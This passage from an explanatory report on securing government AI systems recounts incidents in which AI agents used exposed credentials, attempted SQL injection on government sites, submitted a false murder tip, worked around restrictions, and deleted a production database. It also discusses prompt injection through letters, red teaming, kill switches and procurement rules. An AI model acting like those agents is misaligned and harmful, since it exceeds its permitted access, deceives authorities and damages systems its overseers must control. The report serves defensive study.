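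The American cases were milder. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that one agent found login credentials for Census Bureau data exposed online and used them, and that OpenAI acknowledged the agent should not have done so. The Commerce Department, which runs the Bureau, said the data were public anyway. Other agents copied public information from websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and shared it on an online forum. OpenAI found no use of SEC accounts and no changes to SEC data, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI says its models interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways*. OpenAI said none of the American incidents was a breach (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*).

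An attempt on the Education Department failed. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, an investigation for the research lab Transluce, found that agents sent more than 200,000 requests on 17 June to a department website with civil rights statistics about schools. The agents tried various odd values in the state field, then added a piece of SQL to it, a kind of attack that parameterised queries prevent. The department later said it had found no effect on its website or databases.

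Most likely, nobody had told these agents to hack anything. Their requests matched a question in a Google benchmark that tests how well models find obscure facts. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors per pupil reported as a victim of race-related bullying. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI. OpenAI was still investigating in late September.

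A similar attempt on Library and Archives Canada also failed. On two days in May and June, agents sent 899 requests to its search service, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of the requests contained attack code. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. They also found agents probing websites of the White House, the Justice Department and several US states aggressively, but without hacking. None of the activity they examined reached non-public information. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026) adds that agents guessed file names and used disposable email addresses. One tried to register for a US economic statistics service under the name "OpenAI Research".

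On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to claim that it had seen someone matching a description near the scene of an unsolved murder. Anthropic reported on 9 October that it had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

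The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. Police have not explained why, but most spam filters are learned models, so a government model may have correctly filtered out the false tip. In another incident, Claude submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic described most of the behaviour it reported as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026).

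Public bodies can also cause such incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute found that its own test agents had exceeded their limits on the developer site GitHub, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The intruders in these incidents were AI agents, and none of the incidents was an attack on a government's model. The agents targeted websites, databases and forms, and when they tried to break in, they used exposed credentials or looked for conventional flaws. No government body has reported that the agents altered a model's weights or misled a model into a wrong decision. The agents do not seem to have been hijacked by prompt injection either. MeriTalk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" in the Hugging Face case.

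The incidents do show that agents can easily send as many queries as attacks on models need. The Education Department incident involved 200,000 requests, while recent black-box evasion techniques typically use fewer than 1,000 and copying the 100-input fraud model takes 101. If a public website returned a model's scores, an agent could copy a simple model with a small fraction of that many requests.

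### Do attackers prefer easier methods?

Few attacks may be on record because attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but a criminal may care more about time.

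Research papers contain little information about such costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 were about adversarial machine learning, and only three of those included a cost in dollars. In many papers, researchers also test a model in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to get through a whole system. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers, and the first ones block bulk activity, including the repeated queries that someone would use to probe the model. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so spammers may not know what stopped them. The benefits office has similar protection because it replies after three weeks and uses human investigators.

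Studies of network intrusion detectors reach the same conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients, that the detector isn't designed to answer their queries, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. But both this paper and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cite work by Apruzzese for their evidence about real attackers, so the repeated claim that real attackers don't use gradients rests on fewer observations than the number of papers suggests.

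### Or do attacks go unseen?

The phishing study was also unlikely to find the most successful attacks, because the researchers examined pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A well-calculated adversarial example could make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would then never have reached an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues cannot yet prove that any real attackers compute gradients, but they acknowledge that some may, and they call for research into the forensics of adversarial examples.

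Looking for gradient-based attacks may also miss simpler attacks on models. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and repeat. The gang that resubmitted rejected benefit claims in the UK until they succeeded did something similar by hand, whether or not a model was involved in rejecting them.

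Public bodies can miss incidents involving AI agents. Services Australia learned of the June break-in only when OpenAI wrote to it 84 days later, and the prime minister said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it. Philadelphia's police learned of the false tip from Anthropic after 81 days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police as calling the delay "unacceptable". The developers were slow too, and Metz, Stone and Bleiberg note in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the agents mostly acted without their makers knowing in real time.

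An agency that can miss an intruder writing files to its server can also miss a fraudulent claim with a score of 0.2. But the agent incidents came to light once people searched for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a search that found four models had reached the open internet during tests. Transluce found the American and Canadian attempts because the agents had sent their requests through a Portuguese web archive and another public service, which kept records. Agencies do not seem to have published any comparable search of the inputs to their own models.

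The costs may also have changed since 2022. A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues said the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks with no obvious common pattern, not calculating an adversarial example. AI can now do much of that programming, as it did for the attackers in Mexico. But it also makes conventional attacks cheaper, so criminals may still prefer them.

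Attackers' preference for easier methods is the more convincing explanation for the lack of reported cases of calculated evasion, because forged documents and cropped logos still work. Identity fraud also tends to be discovered, since money goes missing and the real claimant may complain. The lack of reported cases is much weaker evidence that privacy attacks are rare, because membership inference uses ordinary queries and a person whose record it exposes may never find out.

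## What can an agency do to protect its systems?

Suppose the benefits office buys two systems. One is a contractor's claims-screening model, which gives every claim a fraud score. The other is a software company's assistant for caseworkers, built on a language model, which can read letters, search case files and send messages. The defences described in earlier sections make particular attacks harder, but some will still succeed, so the office also has to limit the harm they can do.

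### Listing what each system can reach

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, what they could reach through it and how much that would matter.

| | Claims-screening model | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Entries on the claim form, and past claims whenever the office retrains it | Letters, emails, case files and search results |
| What it can do | Produce a score | Open files and send messages |
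| Likely attackers | Dishonest claimants, gangs with stolen identities, a dishonest contractor | Anyone who can send the office a document or tamper with a connected tool |
| Failures the office can tolerate | Some missed frauds and some needless investigations | A poor summary that the caseworker notices and corrects |
| Failures it cannot tolerate | A trick that lets a whole gang through for months | One letter that exposes thousands of people's files |

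The lists help the office decide where to spend its money. Suppose the assistant can open 20,000 case files, 1% of malicious letters hijack it, and each hijacking exposes every file it can open. The average malicious letter exposes 200 files. A more robust model that cut the success rate to 0.1% would reduce this to 20. If the office instead kept the weaker model but let it open only the file it was summarising, the average would fall to 0.01. The claims model only produces a score, so it has no such permissions to remove, and the office has to put its effort into finding the frauds the model misses.

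The most detailed official advice on AI agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking every action.

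The office's list therefore has to include the tools connected to each system and everyone who relies on its output. In an earlier example, hidden text in a letter made the assistant report that an employer had confirmed a claimant's wages, and the caseworker entered this in the claims model. The office can keep such false confirmations out of the model by accepting confirmations only from employers. The six agencies also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent, since an organisation may be able to simplify or drop the task.

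### Testing before release

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make a system fail, whereas an ordinary acceptance test measures how often a model is right on typical cases. For the claims model, the office could give testers 200 past frauds and let them change only the entries that a claimant controls. It would record how many of the claims then scored below 0.7, how many attempts this took and what each change would cost a real fraudster. For the assistant, testers could set up a copy of the system with invented case files, plant instructions in letters and count how often data left the system.

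A test in which every attack fails is weaker evidence of security than it seems. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 failed attacks, the office can be fairly confident only that the success rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures. Even then, the result covers only attacks like those the testers tried, and CAISI's experiment showed that new attacks can succeed much more often.

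Agents are especially hard to test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing an agent with different tools and degrees of autonomy, and running it many times on the same task. They warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate their security reliably. They therefore advise organisations to introduce agents in stages. The office could first let the assistant summarise letters for one team but not send anything, and add permissions only if that goes well.

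The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main rules on AI for US federal agencies. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it. An agency that cannot see the model or its data may send queries and observe the answers, or give test data to the vendor and receive the results. OMB counts evasion among the risks of using AI but does not tell agencies to attempt it in their tests, so an agency could apparently comply by testing the model only on ordinary claims.

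A second memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells agencies to run independent evaluations on their own data and to keep those data from the vendor. Withholding the data stops a contractor from fitting the model to the test, but it does not stop the contractor from hiding a backdoor in the model.

### Permissions, logs and random checks

An AI agent can do serious damage without an attacker if it has more access than it needs. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an accident in May at PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses. During a routine task, an AI agent came across mismatched credentials and responded by deleting a production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent was allowed to run such commands without asking anyone.

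An organisation can limit how long an agent's permissions last, as well as what they allow. At a December event for federal agencies, John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT recommended temporary permissions that cover one task, MeriTalk reported. The six agencies advise checking an agent's permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval that the system granted at start-up and never reviewed. In the benefits office, the assistant's access to a claimant's file would end when it finished the summary.

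The office should know who has permission to change the claims model's weights, threshold and training data, and require a second person to approve each change. It should also record every claim's entries, its score and the version of the model that produced the score. If investigators later discover a trick, they can search the old claims for it.

The assistant's log needs to show which documents it read, which tools it used and where it sent anything. The assistant must not be able to alter that log. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The office also has to keep logs long enough. Services Australia learned of an intrusion after 84 days, when a 60-day log would have been useless. But the logs will contain personal data from letters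 and files, so keeping them longer makes them a more attractive target.

The office can investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims to find out which were fraudulent, since logs alone can't show this. If it checks 2% of them, a gang that gets 50 claims past the model has a 64% chance of having at least one investigated, and investigators can then look for others with the same phone number or bank account. A person who files one false claim has only a 2% chance of being checked. Random checks also give the office training records that the model did not select, which makes it easier to notice that a kind of fraud has been getting through.

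### Stopping a system and working without it

The office needs a way to stop the assistant without its cooperation, such as cancelling its credentials and cutting its network connections. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told an October conference covered by MeriTalk (2026). He wanted the employees responsible for an agent to have a "kill switch". Another vendor, Appgate, is developing an automatic one, reasoning that an agent can leak data before security staff have read the alert.

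An automatic switch can also react to false alarms, which an attacker might trigger on purpose by sending the office suspicious letters until the assistant shuts down. For the benefits office this would be only a nuisance, because caseworkers can read the letters themselves, unless the office has cut their numbers on the assumption that the assistant will always be available.

Switching off the claims model costs more. Suppose the office receives 2,000 claims a week, of which 40 are fraudulent, and can investigate 100. With the model's help, investigators find 30 of the frauds. If they chose 100 claims at random, they would find about two. A simple written rule, such as checking every bank account that three or more claims share, might find 12. (All these figures are invented.)

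Suppose a gang learns to get ten of the 30 past the model. The model still finds 20, so the office would do better to keep it running and add a rule aimed at the gang. The office should switch the model off only if it expects the model to do worse than the written rule, or if the model is harming honest claimants. It has to prepare and test the written rule beforehand, while it still has the model's results for comparison.

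Sometimes the best fallback is an earlier version of the system. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to return to the previous version if a new one performs badly. This works well for the claims model, because the office can restore the old weights and rescore recent claims. However, restoring an old version of the assistant does not unsend an email it has already sent.

### Can a person check every step?

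US officials disagreed in public on 21 October 2026 about whether to keep a human in the loop when using AI. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called doing so "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop and that his agency was taking this approach.

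Rojas would give agents minimal privileges, never his own, and would let them run without a person only in an agency with good risk management, a well-understood network and continuous monitoring. Phogat did not say how often a person should intervene, and it is unclear from the reports whether he meant that a person should approve every step or supervise the task as a whole.

Suppose a caseworker gives the assistant 30 tasks a day, each task has eight steps, and each approval takes her 20 seconds. Approving every step would take her 80 minutes a day. If she approved only the one step in 20 that sends or changes something, she would have 12 approvals, which would take four minutes.

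The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the second approach. They want humans to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. They also suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions. This offers less protection if all the agents run on the same model and share its weaknesses.

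As Rojas says, nobody can check every step of a busy agent. But a lack of staff is also a reason to give agents less to do, and his own conditions are demanding. Monitoring needs people too, since somebody has to respond to the alerts. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports similar concerns about automating security work from Nick Marinos of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. He said that many risks still require a person to resolve them, and that automated systems with poor data could introduce new vulnerabilities.

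Investigators already review claims flagged by the claims model, but they normally see only those that score above 0.7. A successful evasion attack keeps a fraudulent claim from scoring that high, so it doesn't reach them. Reviewing flagged claims more carefully would protect honest claimants from the model's mistakes, but it wouldn't catch the frauds that the model missed.

### What to put in the contract

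A vendor controls much of what an agency needs to test, monitor and investigate an AI system. OMB's memo on buying AI requires contracts to let agencies monitor and evaluate a system regularly, and to give them the access and time to test it independently. Vendors may not use non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. The rules apply to contracts that result from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, according to National Law Review, and to older contracts when an agency renews them.

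The memo would cover the claims model, but it does not mention poisoning or set a deadline for reporting attacks. So the office should ask the contractor for signed records of where the training data came from, hashes of the data and weights, and prompt notice of any intrusion at the contractor. The office should also agree with the contractor on who may keep a copy of the weights and who may retrain the model.

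The memo may not cover the assistant, because OMB excludes common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor that suggests text. The memo would probably cover an assistant that the office buys for its AI functions, but it might not cover one included as a small feature of the office's email software.

Contract terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026 for language models that handle government data. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that contractors must report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and send daily updates until they resolve it. They must also keep government data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. If a system retrieves documents or acts as an agent, the contractor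 must provide an audit trail that summarises the steps the system recorded.

GSA's AI contracting clause lets the government run its own automated assessments and suspend the model at any time, and it expressly covers document and productivity tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A contractor that builds its product on another company's model remains responsible even though it doesn't control that model (Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026)).

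The clause has limits that matter after an attack. The 72-hour period begins when the contractor discovers an incident, so it never starts if nobody notices a leak. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that metadata and logs do not count as "data outputs" under the clause. An agency that wants the full logs rather than just the summary of steps should ask for them specifically. The clause also would not have covered the AI agents that probed government websites in 2026, because they were not working under a contract with those agencies.

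The clause applies automatically only to new GSA solicitations, though contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a deviation from its regulations, so it took effect immediately, and GSA plans formal rulemaking later. Because the clause covers only language models, the office would have to negotiate similar terms for the claims model.

Another set of required contract terms has little to do with security. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026 so that contracts for language models require compliance with the unbiased AI principles. An assistant that complies fully could still disclose a claimant's file to an unauthorized person.

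### What US agencies have to do

OMB's memo on using AI binds federal agencies but not the states, which run many American benefit programmes. It also exempts national security systems. If the benefits office were a federal agency, the memo would cover its claims model, because OMB does not exclude learned models for being simple and presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact. The assistant would also count as high-impact if its summaries became a principal basis for decisions about benefits, even if a caseworker made the final decision.

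For high-impact uses, agencies must test before deployment, assess the likely effects, monitor performance and security, train staff and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these measures, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

These duties have two main exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and more than half of the federal AI uses with a known status were at or before the pilot stage in 2025. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

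Agencies also have some freedom to decide what counts as high-impact. OMB presumes that screening before federal employment is high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, said that AI uses that help evaluate applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Both positions can hold if the AI only assists and a person makes the decision on other grounds, but outsiders can't easily check whether this is the case.

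There is little public evidence on compliance. The published waivers show which agencies have excused themselves from a requirement, but not how well the others tested their systems. OMB requires an independent reviewer for each impact assessment, but that reviewer works for the agency whose system is being assessed. Rojas's remarks suggest that at least one large department lacks the staff for close supervision, though he was describing agents in general and did not say his department was breaking any rule. According to ExecutiveGov, an official at the Government Accountability Office has suggested that Congress revisit the main federal law on information security in 2027 to deal with AI.

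### Guidance, standards and European law

The May 2026 guidance on agents is not binding. Taken literally, it would rule out the office's assistant, because the six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a claimant's file is sensitive. An office that goes ahead anyway should at least record why and keep the assistant's access as narrow as possible.

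In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added a section on agents to its technical standard for government AI. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring and ways to halt an agent.

*AI Data Security* is more useful for protecting the claims model. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published it in May 2025. It recommends tracking where training data came from, using digital signatures to detect changes, encrypting the data and watching for shifts in incoming records. This guidance is also voluntary, and a signed record can still come from an attacker, such as the gang in the poisoning example.

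NIST has been adapting to AI the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies already use. In August 2025 it proposed separate sets of controls for predictive models, generative assistants, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The benefits office would need at least two of these sets. The proposal created no new duties. However, OMB already requires an official to authorise any AI system that an agency operates as an information system before the agency deploys it, and that official could ask for such controls. In February 2026, a NIST centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. David Soto, the security chief of the company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting".

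Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more specific than the American memos. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security measures must address threats including data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that only prepares a summary may not count as high-risk. The duty falls mainly on the provider, which would be the contractor, or the office itself if it built the model.

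The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. An agency should check the amended text before it signs a contract, because the date determines whether a new system has to comply on delivery. It can also require the same protections in the contract, so that they apply whatever the date.

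The British government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles that cover stages from design to the disposal of data and models. They include assessing threats, protecting the supply chain, testing and monitoring. The European standards body ETSI has since turned the code into a standard for AI models and systems. The standard is also voluntary, but an agency can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.
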